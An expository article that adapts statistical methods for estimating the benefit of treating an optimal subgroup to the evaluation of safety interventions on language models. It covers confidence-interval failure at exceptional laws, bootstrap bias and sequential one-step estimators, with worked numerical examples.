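# Estimating how much a safety intervention helps on the prompts where it works, when it may help on none

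## The quantity to be estimated

Developers add safety interventions to large language models, such as a system prompt that tells the model what to refuse, a filter that screens requests or answers, a steering method that shifts the model's internal activations as it generates text, or further training (fine-tuning). To test an intervention, a developer runs the model on a set of prompts with and without it, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The usual result is a single number, the difference between the two rates of safe responses.

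That number can hide differences between kinds of prompt. An intervention may stop role-play attacks, have no effect on attacks in cipher, and make the answers to some other kind of prompt worse. A developer may then want to switch the intervention on only where it helps, and to know how much safer this makes the model, with a reliable margin of error. Statisticians in medicine have studied a problem of the same form, which is to estimate how much a population would gain if doctors gave a treatment only to the patients it helps. The problem is hard, especially when the treatment may help nobody.

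### Prompts, outcomes and effects

*Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal Subgroup* (Luedtke and van der Laan, 2016) describes each patient by three variables, which can also describe prompts. W is the covariates, meaning whatever the developer knows about a prompt before the model answers, such as its topic, its language, the type of attack, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). A is 1 if the model answers with the intervention and 0 if it answers without it, which is the baseline. Y is the outcome, here a score of 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe.

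In a randomised test, a coin toss decides A for each prompt, so the two groups differ only by chance before the model responds. If testers instead applied the intervention mostly to prompts that looked dangerous, the comparison would mix the effect of the intervention with the difficulty of the prompts. *Selecting optimal subgroups for treatment using many covariates* (VanderWeele, Luedtke and colleagues, 2018) uses the language of potential outcomes. Every patient has one outcome that would follow treatment and another that would follow no treatment, and a trial reveals only one of the two. With a language model, a developer can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a balanced design of this sort to study how the wording of instructions affects task performance. Even so, each run yields one sampled response, and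 a second run of the same prompt may differ.

The conditional effect compares the two conditions among prompts of one kind:

b(W) = E[Y | A = 1, W] − E[Y | A = 0, W],

where E stands for the mean. If b(W) is +0.20 for some kind of prompt, the intervention yields 20 more safe responses per 100 such prompts. The conditional effect is still an average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes it as the finest summary of mean effects that the observed covariates can support, and differences among prompts with identical covariates cancel inside it. A conditional effect of zero may mean that the intervention changes nothing. It may also mean that the intervention turns one response in ten from unsafe to safe and another one in ten from safe to unsafe.

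Interpreting b(W) as the effect of the intervention requires assumptions, which *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) sets out for patients. The recorded outcome must be the patient's potential outcome under the treatment they actually received (consistency). One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome (no interference). Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity), and among patients with the same covariates, the choice of treatment must not depend on their potential outcomes (randomisation). Wang and Tom also assume that the patients are independent draws from one population.

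A developer who assigns the intervention by coin toss guarantees positivity and randomisation, and can do so more easily than a hospital. It is much less clear whether the prompts of a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) resemble independent patients, or whether a judge's label can stand in for a clinical outcome such as death. The statisticians wrote their theorems for patients, so applying them to prompts still needs its own justification.

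### Four kinds of prompt, and what the intervention is worth

Suppose that a developer's prompts fall into four equally common kinds, with these invented rates of safe responses:

| Kind of prompt | Share | Safe at baseline | Safe with intervention | Conditional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 25% | 60% | 80% | +0.20 |
| Direct request | 25% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Cipher | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
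| Long document | 25% | 90% | 82% | −0.08 |

The average effect is (0.20 + 0 + 0 − 0.08)/4 = 0.03. If the developer switches the intervention on for 10,000 prompts, the model gives 300 more safe responses: 500 more on role-play and 200 fewer on long documents. This average is the relevant quantity for someone who must apply the intervention to every prompt or to none.

Now let the developer choose. For any subgroup of prompts, Luedtke and van der Laan add up the conditional effects inside it, each weighted by its share of the population. The total is the rise in the population mean outcome when the subgroup gets the intervention and everyone else gets the baseline. A kind of prompt with a positive effect raises the total and a kind with a negative effect lowers it, so the largest total comes from taking every kind above zero and leaving out every kind below. That maximum is the targeting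 gain,

E[max(b(W), 0)],

and the prompts with b(W) above zero are the benefiting subgroup. In the example only role-play benefits, and the targeting gain is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, or 500 more safe responses in 10,000 with none lost. It answers the question of how much safer the model could become, compared with no intervention at all, if the developer applied the intervention only where it helps.

Direct requests and ciphers add nothing to the total, so four subgroups reach 0.05: role-play alone, role-play with either of the two, and role-play with both. Statisticians use the term exceptional law for a population like this one, in which the conditional effect is exactly zero for a positive share of prompts. The gain is still a single number, but more than one subgroup attains it, and this is one of the cases where the usual confidence intervals are not valid.

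A developer might also report the average effect inside the benefiting subgroup, which is the targeting gain divided by the subgroup's share, or 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. *Estimating and Evaluating the Optimal Subgroup*, a guide to the polle package for the statistical language R, treats a version of this average as a quantity to estimate in its own right. The average does not reflect how common the benefiting prompts are. If role-play made up one prompt in a thousand, the average would still be 0.20, but the targeting gain would fall to 0.0002. In the no-effect case, where b(W) is zero for every kind of prompt, the benefiting subgroup is empty, so the average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, while the targeting gain is 0. Since no developer can rule out this case before the test, it makes sense to estimate the targeting gain, which is defined whether or not the intervention has an effect.

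Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, consider a different quantity, the gain from targeting over giving everyone the best single option. In the example, the best single option is to apply the intervention everywhere, which is worth 0.03, so targeting adds 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. A developer who already runs the intervention on all traffic would want this figure, because targeting costs money (something has to sort the prompts) and can go wrong. Li and Brunskill point out that effects must vary for targeting to add anything, but that variation alone is not enough. If the effects were +0.20, +0.10, +0.10 and +0.02, the average effect and the targeting gain would both be 0.105, so targeting would add nothing and the developer should leave the intervention on for everything.

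VanderWeele and colleagues show that when treatment has costs or side effects, the best rule treats those whose conditional effect exceeds some threshold above zero. When only a fixed percentage of the population can be treated, treatment should go to those with the largest conditional effects. If the developer could apply the intervention to only 10% of prompts, all of them would be role-play prompts and the gain would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. They also warn against the practice in medical subgroup analysis of searching for the split that makes two groups differ most. If the two zero effects in the example were +0.05 instead, that split would still be role-play against everything else, but a developer who applied the intervention only to role-play would miss the smaller benefits and gain 0.05 out of a possible 0.075.

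All of these figures depend on what the developer records. If W did not distinguish role-play from long documents, the two would merge into one kind with an average effect of +0.06, and the targeting gain would drop from 0.05 to 0.03. Finer covariates never lower the true gain, but they leave fewer prompts of each kind for estimating the effects.

### The best subgroup and the learned subgroup

The gain of 0.05 comes from using the intervention on the truly best subgroup, but no developer knows for certain which prompts are in it. The developer has to learn a subgroup from test data. Suppose noise makes long documents look as if they benefit, and the developer switches the intervention on for both role-play and long documents. The true gain is then 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the shortfall of 0.02 is called the regret. Adding ciphers by mistake would not have changed the gain, because the effect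 there is zero. No learned subgroup can do better than the best one, and a bad one does harm. For example, using the intervention on long documents alone lowers the mean outcome by 0.02.

Montoya, Skeem and colleagues (2021), in *Performance and Application of Estimators for the Value of an Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, distinguish the value of a rule fixed before the study, the value of the best rule, and the value of the rule learned from the data. They say the learned rule matters in practice because the best rule is unknown, so people will probably use the learned one. Nordland and Holst (2022), in *Policy Learning with the polle package*, go further and say that the best rule's value is arguably less relevant in practice, since nobody will ever implement that rule. They add that estimating the learned rule's value avoids the non-regularity that arises in estimating the best rule's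 value. An estimation problem is non-regular when the limiting distribution of any estimator depends on changes in the truth too small to detect.

Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) argue for estimating the value of the best rule in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment strategy*. They argue that clinicians will improve on a learned rule as they find out more, so practice will eventually approach the best rule. The best rule's value is also an upper bound on what the treatment can achieve. For prompts, the upper bound seems the stronger reason, because gradual improvement assumes that the population stays the same while people learn, whereas attackers change their methods.

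A developer about to ship a particular sorting rule wants to know that rule's gain. Someone deciding whether the intervention deserves more work wants to know the best subgroup's gain, because if even that is tiny, no better use of the same covariates will make the intervention worthwhile. The learned subgroup's gain never exceeds the best subgroup's, so a valid lower limit for the learned gain is also a valid lower limit for the best gain. A valid upper limit for the learned gain, however, may be too low for the best gain.

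Cross-validation adds a further complication. The analyst splits the data into parts, learns a subgroup on all but one part, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. The scores then belong to several slightly different subgroups. As Montoya and colleagues make explicit, they estimate the average of those subgroups' true values, rather than the value of any single subgroup that someone might deploy.

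### Intervals, and using the same data twice

An estimate from a finite set of prompts depends partly on which prompts were used. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated datasets, should capture the true value 95% of the time. The interval's coverage is the share of datasets in which it actually does. In the example, a test with 1,000 independent prompts in each condition would give a margin of about 0.04 on either side of the estimated average effect, so an estimate of 0.03 would have an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.07. If a supposed 95% interval really has 80% coverage, one interval in five misses the true value, and the analyst cannot tell from a single dataset whether theirs is one of them.

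Repeated datasets have to come from some population. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. The targeting gain also concerns a wider population, the prompts the model will receive, of which the test set is a sample.

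Choosing a subgroup and scoring it on the same data tends to overstate the gain. Suppose the intervention has no effect, but chance gives the four kinds of prompt estimated effects of +0.03, −0.02, +0.01 and −0.04. A developer who keeps the two positive kinds and adds up their contributions reports a gain of (0.03 + 0.01)/4 = 0.01, although the true gain is zero. The reported gain cannot be negative, because the developer drops every kind whose estimate is below zero. The same chance results that put a kind in the subgroup are also used to measure how well the subgroup does. This bias also occurs, to a lesser degree, when some of the effects are real. Montoya and colleagues report that earlier simulations found it when a rule was learned and scored on the same data. Scoring on fresh prompts removes the bias but leaves fewer prompts for learning the rule.

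Luedtke and van der Laan illustrate the danger with a trial of aspirin, in which a strong overall benefit became an apparent harm for patients born under two signs of the zodiac. They describe the benefit as preventing heart attacks, but the trial, ISIS-2, counted deaths in the month after a suspected heart attack. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports 804 deaths from vascular causes with aspirin and 1,016 without it, in groups of about 8,600 patients each. The investigators then divided the patients by birth sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results, and combined Libra and Gemini. Under those two signs, 150 patients died with aspirin and 147 without. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* recounts that the editors of the *Lancet* had wanted a table of subgroups, and that the investigators, to make a point about such analyses, agreed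 on condition that birth signs came first.

Using star signs as covariates shows how a subgroup learned from the data can mislead. Giving aspirin to everyone goes with 212 fewer deaths, and giving it to everyone except Libra and Gemini appears to go with 215 fewer, so the learned subgroup looks slightly better. But if aspirin works equally well under every sign, and cuts deaths by about a fifth as it did in the whole trial, then withholding it from those patients would have led to roughly 30 more deaths in a group of that size. Such findings sometimes mislead doctors and regulators too. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study that seemed to show no benefit from aspirin for women after a minor stroke. The study included only 179 women, and US regulators approved the drug for this use in men alone until 1998.

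Astrological subgroups make a good test because nobody believes that star signs change how well a treatment works. Luedtke and van der Laan want a procedure robust enough that an analyst who gave it star signs would learn that they have no bearing on whether aspirin works.

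## Proofs that ordinary confidence intervals fail

The ordinary 95% confidence interval is an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works when the error of the estimate, multiplied by the square root of the sample size n, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero as n grows, and when the analyst can estimate the spread of that distribution from the data. Both conditions hold for the average effect of an intervention, but either may fail for the targeting gain. The function max(b, 0) has a kink at zero, so the error may not approach a normal distribution if the intervention has no effect on some kinds of prompt. If no kind of prompt benefits, the spread shrinks to zero. These failures have different causes, so a method that repairs one may not repair the other.

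### The kink at zero

For a single kind of prompt with conditional effect b, the gain is max(b, 0), because the developer leaves the intervention off when b is below zero. The slope of this function is 1 when b is positive and 0 when b is negative, so it has no single slope at zero.

When the true effect is well above zero, a random error in the estimated effect produces an equal error in the estimated gain, and positive and negative errors cancel on average. When the true effect is exactly zero, a positive error produces a positive estimated gain, but a negative error produces an estimated gain of zero. In this case, if the estimated effect is normal with standard error s, the estimated gain averages about 0.4s, although the true gain is zero.

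In a population with many kinds of prompt, the kink causes trouble at exceptional laws, which are distributions where the conditional effect is exactly zero for a positive share of prompts. Luedtke and van der Laan, in their paper on the optimal value, take the term from James Robins's 2004 work. They consider it limiting to exclude such laws, since a treatment often does nothing for some patients. Similarly, a filter that never fires on a certain kind of prompt leaves the model's answers to it unchanged, so the conditional effect there is exactly zero.

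A precise statement of the problem needs the idea of a path. Statisticians start from the true distribution of the data and build a family of nearby distributions, indexed by a small number ε, with the true one at ε = 0. Each member of the family multiplies the true probabilities by factors close to 1:

covariates: 1 + ε S₁(W)

outcomes: 1 + ε S₂(Y | A, W),

where S₁ and S₂ are bounded functions with mean zero, so that the probabilities still add up to one. Along such a path the targeting gain is an ordinary function of ε, which may or may not have a slope at ε = 0. The gain is pathwise differentiable if one fixed function D gives the slope along every path, as the mean of D × (S₁ + S₂). This D is the influence function. It gives each observation's first-order contribution to the estimator's error, and its variance sets the width of the usual interval. If no such D exists, the usual interval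 has no foundation.

In the example with four kinds of prompt, 95% of direct requests get a safe answer with or without the intervention. If a path changes the rate with the intervention to 0.95 + ε, the gain along that path is 0.05 + 0.25 × max(ε, 0), because direct requests make up a quarter of the population. The slope is 0.25 for positive ε and 0 for negative ε, and no single D can produce both.

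### When the best outcome is differentiable

Luedtke and van der Laan proved exactly which populations have this problem. Their Theorem 1 is about the optimal value, which is the mean outcome under the best rule. It also applies to the targeting gain, because the gain is the optimal value minus the baseline mean, and the baseline mean has no kink.

The theorem assumes that every kind of prompt has some chance of each condition, that outcomes are bounded, and that the influence function has finite variance. A coin-toss test with scores between 0 and 1 satisfies all of these. The optimal value is then pathwise differentiable if and only if

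Pr{b(W) ≠ 0, or Var(Y | A = 1, W) = Var(Y | A = 0, W) = 0} = 1.

The condition requires almost every prompt to be of a kind on which either the intervention has some effect or the outcome never varies, with or without the intervention. Luedtke and van der Laan prove that the condition is necessary by constructing a path on which the slopes from the left and from the right differ, as in the case of direct requests above.

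Outcomes without variance are exempt because a path multiplies probabilities. If the model answered every direct request safely in both conditions, an unsafe answer has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so no path can move the effect away from zero. Luedtke and van der Laan explain the exemption in terms of estimation. Without variance, any sample that contains both treated and untreated people from the group is enough to determine the effect exactly. Their example is a group of people who cannot catch a disease whether or not they receive treatment, and whom researchers cannot identify in advance. They do not expect the exemption to matter for most data, but it could matter for safety scores, because a model may answer every prompt of some kind safely. In the running example, the exemption would not be enough, because the intervention also has no effect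 on cipher prompts, and their outcomes vary a great deal.

Robins and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Discussion of “Dynamic treatment regimes”*, point out that a 2013 monograph by van der Laan contained an incorrect theorem, which stated that the optimal value is pathwise differentiable at every law, including exceptional ones. They traced the error to the proof's use of the chain rule on a composition of functions, one of which has no derivative at exceptional laws. They also describe a simple version of the problem, in which a study compares four possible sequences of treatment and the analyst estimates the mean outcome of each and reports the largest. If two or more of the true means tie for first place, the largest estimate is not a regular estimator of the largest true mean. A developer who decides whether to use the intervention on some kind of prompt is also choosing the larger of two means,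 which tie when the effect is zero.

### What no estimator can do

Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, proved strict limits on what a better estimator or a bias correction can achieve. Their results cover any target that is not differentiable in the data distribution, and they name optimal treatment rules as one application.

A test with n prompts cannot reliably distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of order 1/√n, because the standard error is of the same order. An estimator is regular if its error, multiplied by √n, has the same limiting distribution for all truths within that distance of each other. It is locally unbiased if the limiting distribution has mean zero for each of them. Hirano and Porter showed that neither kind of estimator exists where the left and right slopes of the quantity being estimated differ along some path.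 They also ruled out estimators that fall below the truth with the same fixed probability for all nearby truths. A confidence limit with exactly 97.5% coverage across all those truths would be such an estimator, so none exists near an exceptional law.

The reason is easiest to see with one kind of prompt and a true effect of h/√n. In a large test, the data carry about as much information on h as a single draw from a normal distribution centred on h. The average of any estimator computed from that draw is a smooth function of h, because the normal density varies smoothly with h. The target, max(h, 0), has a kink at zero, so no smooth function can match it everywhere. Every estimator is therefore biased for some effects near zero, and removing the bias at one value of h leaves or creates bias at others.

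Luedtke and van der Laan stress that the impossibility concerns the local version of unbiasedness. If the population stays fixed while the number of prompts grows, an estimator's bias can vanish faster than 1/√n, even at an exceptional law, and their sequential one-step estimator achieves this under stated conditions. An analyst can also give up exact coverage and ask for a confidence limit whose coverage is at least 97.5% for all nearby truths. Hirano and Porter suggest one-sided criteria of this type, and another that judges an estimator by its worst performance over the nearby truths. An interval with guaranteed coverage may be wider than necessary.

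Changing the target can also avoid the irregularity. Robins and Rotnitzky discuss patients who receive treatment in two stages, where the best first treatment depends on the rule for choosing the second. If the analyst learns the second-stage rule from half of the data and uses the other half to find the best first treatment under that rule, the problem is regular, because the rule is fixed before the second half is used. Using the same data for both steps makes the problem irregular again. Learning a subgroup from some prompts and measuring its gain on fresh ones avoids the kink in the same way.

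### Resampling when the effect is near zero

When analysts have no formula for a standard error, they often use the bootstrap. They draw n prompts at random, with replacement, from the n prompts in the test, recompute the estimate, and repeat this thousands of times. They then use the differences between the recomputed estimates and the original estimate to approximate the original's unknown error.

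Return to one kind of prompt with a true effect of h/√n. The estimated effect is (h + Z)/√n, where Z is normal noise whose spread does not depend on n. The error of the estimated gain, multiplied by √n, is

max(h + Z, 0) − max(h, 0).

Resampling adds a second dose of noise, Z*, with the same spread. The difference between the recomputed gain and the original estimate, multiplied by √n, is

max(h + Z + Z*, 0) − max(h + Z, 0).

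The bootstrap formula has h + Z where the true formula has h. This would not matter for the average effect, which involves no maximum, because the expressions would reduce to Z and Z*, which have the same distribution. With the kink, however, the distribution of the error depends on how far h is from zero, and Z does not become small relative to h as n grows. If h is 0, the true error is zero half of the time and positive the other half. But if a developer's data happen to put Z two standard deviations above zero, the bootstrap differences will look almost normal, and if Z is two standard deviations below zero, almost all of them will be zero.

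Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, and the developer forms a 95% interval by subtracting the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the bootstrap differences from the estimate. If the estimated effect is below about two standard errors, the upper limit is twice the estimated gain. The whole interval therefore lies below the true gain whenever the estimated effect is less than half the true effect, which happens in 31% of datasets. In another 2.5%, the whole interval lies above the true gain. The interval thus covers the true gain only about 67% of the time, whether there are a thousand prompts or a million, provided that the true effect equals one standard error in each case.

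The calculation holds even if real interventions rarely have an effect of exactly zero. With 400 prompts per condition and a safe rate near 0.8, one standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so an intervention that really raises the safe rate by 2.8 points gets an interval that misses one time in three. A larger test would easily distinguish that effect from zero, but smaller effects would then be about one standard error in size and would have the same problem.

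### A variance that shrinks to zero

Even where the kink does no damage, the interval needs a reliable width. For an observation with covariates w, condition a and outcome y, the influence function that Luedtke and van der Laan use in their subgroup paper is

1[b(w) > 0] × {(2a − 1)/P(a | w) × (y − E[Y | a, w]) + b(w)} − Ψ.

Here 1[b(w) > 0] equals 1 for prompts in the benefiting subgroup and 0 otherwise, P(a | w) is the probability of assigning the prompt to the condition it received, which is 1/2 if a coin toss decides, and Ψ is the targeting gain. A prompt outside the subgroup contributes only −Ψ. A prompt inside it also contributes the effect for its kind, plus a correction for how far its own outcome differed from the expected one. The usual estimator, called a one-step estimator, adds the average of this function over the data to a first estimate of the gain, to remove most of the bias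 in that estimate.

If no prompt benefits, the indicator is 0 everywhere, so Ψ is 0. The influence function is then zero for every observation and has zero variance. The optimal value generally does not have this problem, because a developer who applies the intervention to no prompt still has to estimate the mean outcome under the baseline, and that estimate has ordinary sampling error. Subtracting the baseline mean removes this error.

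Luedtke and van der Laan give two conditions under which the usual interval is valid. The first, (Lim), is that the mean squared difference between the estimated influence function and some fixed function goes to zero as n grows. The second, (V+), is that this fixed function has a variance above zero. The analyst must also avoid heavy overfitting, and a remainder term must shrink faster than 1/√n. When a coin toss with known probability assigns the intervention, the remainder is just the regret of the learned subgroup. Effects of exactly zero cause no regret, but many effects close to zero can keep the regret from shrinking fast enough.

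Under these conditions, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors covers the true gain with a probability that approaches 95%. Luedtke and van der Laan argue that (Lim) and (V+) are unlikely to both hold in three kinds of population. Their argument, which concerns how reasonable estimates behave, shows that the usual guarantee is missing but does not prove that every such interval has poor coverage.

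**Zero effect in some strata.** In the running example, the estimated effect for ciphers will be above zero in about half of all datasets, however large they are. Whether the learned subgroup includes ciphers therefore remains a matter of chance, and (Lim) fails because the estimated influence function never approaches a fixed limit. Including ciphers doesn't change the true gain, but it changes the width of the interval. With 1,000 prompts in each condition, the usual margin is 2.0 points if the subgroup is role-play alone and 3.1 points if it also contains ciphers and direct requests. Luedtke and van der Laan emphasise that the value of a learned rule can converge quickly to the best value even when the rule itself never converges.

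A common fix is to learn the subgroup on one half of the data and score it on the other, but the interval is then about 1.4 times as wide as one that uses nearly all the data for scoring. Luedtke and van der Laan warn that if the analyst swaps the halves and averages the two estimates to recover the lost precision, the standard interval for the average is not valid at exceptional laws. Each half helps to choose the subgroup that the other half scores, so the two estimates depend on each other in a complicated way. The analyst cannot simplify this dependence by replacing the two learned subgroups with a common limit, because they may not have one.

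**Harm everywhere.** If the intervention makes every kind of prompt worse, a good estimate of the benefiting subgroup shrinks towards the empty set. (Lim) then holds, with a limit of zero, but (V+) fails. The estimate converges to the true gain, which is zero, but the interval can still miss because the standard error also goes to zero. Coverage depends on the ratio of the error to the standard error, and Luedtke and van der Laan point out that nothing controls this ratio. Suppose the error is 1/n and the standard error is 1/n^1.5. With 10,000 prompts, the estimate is wrong by only 0.0001, but this is 100 standard errors, so the interval misses. If the two rates were swapped, the interval would cover every time.

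If the intervention has no effect on any prompt, the outcome depends on how the estimated effects approach zero. If they keep landing on both sides of zero for a positive share of prompts, (Lim) fails. If they all approach from below, (Lim) holds but (V+) fails, as with a harmful intervention. Both conditions can hold if the estimated effect for each kind of prompt settles on one side of zero, and settles above it for a positive share of prompts. That would be unusual, because random error pushes estimates to both sides unless a larger systematic bias keeps them on one.

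### A false gain from 800 prompts

The no-effect case also illustrates how large the error can be in a test of realistic size. Suppose a developer tests an intervention that does nothing, with 400 prompts in each condition, and 80% of answers are safe in both. The developer sorts the prompts into equally common kinds, then uses the same data to choose the subgroup and score it.

With 4 kinds, each has 100 prompts per condition, and the standard error of each estimated effect is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.057. If the estimates are approximately normal, max(estimate, 0) has a mean of 0.399 × 0.057 = 0.023, so the developer will report an average false gain of 2.3 points. With 25 kinds, each has only 16 prompts per condition, the standard error rises to 0.141, and the average false gain is 5.6 points. The standard deviation of the reported gain is about 1.7 points in both cases, because averaging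 over more kinds offsets the greater noise in each.

| Prompts per condition | Kinds of prompt | Average false gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 400 | 25 | 5.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,600 | 4 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,600 | 25 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves both the average false gain and the standard deviation of the estimate. The interval therefore narrows as fast as the bias falls, and more data does not make it more likely to contain the true value of zero. With K equally common kinds of prompt, the average false gain is about 0.68√K standard deviations at any sample size, or 1.4 for 4 kinds and 3.4 for 25. A developer who uses a larger test to distinguish more kinds does even worse. If every kind keeps 16 prompts per condition, the average false gain stays at 5.6 points no matter how many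 prompts there are, while the interval still narrows.

Under the same normal approximation, an interval that treats the chosen subgroup as if the developer had fixed it in advance contains zero in about 89% of datasets with 4 kinds of prompt, but in only about 10% with 25. A popular form of the bootstrap uses the middle 95% of the resampled gains as the interval, which reaches zero only if at least 2.5% of those gains are zero. A resampled gain is zero only when every kind of prompt has a resampled effect of zero or less. This happens often enough in about half of datasets with 4 kinds, and in practically none with 25.

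A developer cannot correct the estimate by subtracting the expected false gain, because the size of that gain depends on the true effects. If all four kinds had a true effect of +0.20, their estimates would almost never fall below zero, the bias would be negligible, and subtracting 2.3 points would understate the gain by about that much. To subtract the right amount, the developer would have to know which effects are near zero, but the test cannot distinguish those effects from zero.

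## A proof for learning the subgroup in sequence

Learning a subgroup on half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half avoids the false gain but makes the estimate less precise. Luedtke and van der Laan recover most of the lost precision with the sequential one-step estimator, which they adapted from an earlier method for data that arrive in a stream. With it, the developer uses nearly every prompt twice, first to score a subgroup learned from earlier prompts and then to help learn the next subgroup.

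### The procedure

The developer puts the n prompts in random order and then takes these steps:

1. Take the first ℓ prompts. Estimate the rate of safe responses for each kind of prompt in each condition, and let the subgroup be the kinds with an estimated effect above zero.
2. On the same prompts, estimate the standard deviation of the scores that this subgroup produces.
3. Score the next chunk of prompts, using that subgroup and those estimated rates.
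4. Add the chunk to the learning data, learn a new subgroup and a new standard deviation, and score the chunk after it. Continue until no prompts remain.
5. Average all the scores, giving each a weight of one over its estimated standard deviation.

The score of prompt j, with covariates w, condition a and outcome y, is

Dⱼ = 1[b̂ⱼ(w) > 0] × {(2a − 1)/P(a | w) × (y − Q̂ⱼ(a, w)) + b̂ⱼ(w)}.

Here Q̂ⱼ(a, w) is the predicted rate of safe responses and b̂ⱼ(w) is the estimated effect, both computed only from chunks before the one containing prompt j. The formula is the previous section's influence function without the final −Ψ, so the scores average to a gain rather than to zero.

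In the running example, suppose the learned subgroup is role-play alone and the predicted rates of safe responses, 80% with the intervention and 60% without it, are correct. A coin toss assigns the intervention, so P(a | w) is 1/2. A role-play prompt with the intervention then scores 2 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.2 = 0.6 if the response is safe and 2 × (0 − 0.8) + 0.2 = −1.4 if it is unsafe. 80% of these responses are safe, so their scores average 0.20, the true effect. Role-play prompts without the intervention score −0.6 if safe and 1.4 if unsafe, which also averages 0.20. Every other prompt scores zero, so the mean over all prompts is the targeting gain, 0.05.

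If σ̂ⱼ is the estimated standard deviation that applies to prompt j, the estimate is

Σ (Dⱼ/σ̂ⱼ) / Σ (1/σ̂ⱼ),

where both sums run over the n − ℓ scored prompts. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × σ̄/√(n − ℓ), with σ̄ = (n − ℓ) / Σ (1/σ̂ⱼ).

The quantity σ̄ is the harmonic mean of the estimated standard deviations. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.46 when the subgroup is role-play alone and 0.71 when the learned subgroup also contains ciphers and direct requests. Each score from a chunk with the larger subgroup therefore gets about two thirds of the weight it would get with role-play alone.

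Suppose the developer has 2,000 prompts, sets ℓ to 200 and relearns the subgroup after every 200. If the subgroup is always role-play alone, the margin is 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 if all 2,000 prompts supplied scores and 2.8 if only half did. If half the scores come from chunks where the subgroup also contains ciphers and direct requests, the margin is 2.6 points.

### Why the subgroup need not settle

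Unlike the usual proof, the proof for the sequential estimator does not require the learned subgroup to approach a fixed limit. Given the earlier prompts, the subgroup that applies to prompt j is fixed, and prompt j is a fresh draw from the population. With coin-toss assignment, the mean of Dⱼ given the earlier prompts therefore equals that subgroup's true gain, which we write Ψⱼ.

The difference Dⱼ − Ψⱼ has mean zero whatever happened before. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the expected winnings from the next round are zero even if the gambler changes the stake after every round based on past results. Swapping two halves of the data and averaging the results breaks the martingale property.

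By a central limit theorem for martingales, such a total is approximately normal if no small group of terms dominates it and the terms' variances, each conditional on the past, add up to a predictable amount. The weights ensure the second condition. Dividing by σ̂ⱼ gives each term a variance of about 1, so the variances add up to about n − ℓ whichever subgroups the developer learned. Without the weights, the total variance would depend on how often ciphers happened to enter the subgroup.

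A short proof in Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Parametric-Rate Inference for One-Sided Differentiable Parameters*, splits the error of the estimate into two parts. For a coin-toss test, the split is

√(n − ℓ)/σ̄ × (estimate − Ψ) = M − R,

M = 1/√(n − ℓ) × Σ (Dⱼ − Ψⱼ)/σ̂ⱼ,

R = 1/√(n − ℓ) × Σ (Ψ − Ψⱼ)/σ̂ⱼ.

M is the martingale part, and its distribution approaches a standard normal. R is the total regret of all the learned subgroups. If R goes to zero, the interval covers the true gain with probability approaching 95%.

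In ordinary problems, the method's interval is asymptotically as narrow as the usual one. This holds if no kind of prompt has an effect of exactly zero, some kinds benefit, the learned subgroup settles, and ℓ becomes a negligible share of n. Luedtke and van der Laan proved that the estimator is efficient under these conditions, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller limiting variance.

One drawback is that shuffling the prompts into a different order gives different subgroups and a somewhat different estimate. Analysts who split their data often repeat the split many times and average the estimates. They justify this by showing that every estimate is approximately an average of the same fixed function over the data. That argument fails here because the function changes with the subgroup. Luedtke and van der Laan leave open whether averaging over orders would preserve the guarantee,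 so a developer should fix one order before looking at the outcomes.

### The five conditions

Theorem 2 of the paper on the optimal value guarantees the two-sided interval under five conditions. The table restates them for the targeting gain, and one column shows what each condition becomes in a coin-toss test that scores responses 1 or 0.

| Condition | What it requires | In a coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|
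| C1 | The number of scored prompts, n − ℓ, grows without limit | The developer ensures it by the choice of ℓ |
| C2 | A few extreme scores do not dominate the total | Holds if the standard deviations stay above some positive number |
| C3 | The estimated variances match, on average, the true variances of the scores given the earlier prompts | Holds for learners that do not overfit heavily |
| C4 | Errors in the assignment probabilities, multiplied by errors in the predicted outcomes, average to less than order 1/√n | Holds automatically |
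| C5 | The regret, weighted by 1/σ̂ⱼ, averages to less than order 1/√n | Remains an assumption |

C4 is not needed because the developer knows the assignment probabilities, so one of the two errors in the product is zero. The predicted rates Q̂ⱼ can then be badly wrong without biasing the score. Suppose the developer learns the subgroup by some other method and predicts a safe rate of zero for every prompt. A role-play prompt then scores 2 for a safe response with the intervention, −2 for a safe response without it, and 0 for an unsafe one. The mean is still (2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.20, but the scores vary more, and the margin in the test of 2,000 prompts grows from 2.1 to 3.9 points. Luedtke and van der Laan add that the predictions need not converge as the data grow. Their result assumes that no outcomes are missing, so the judge must label every response.

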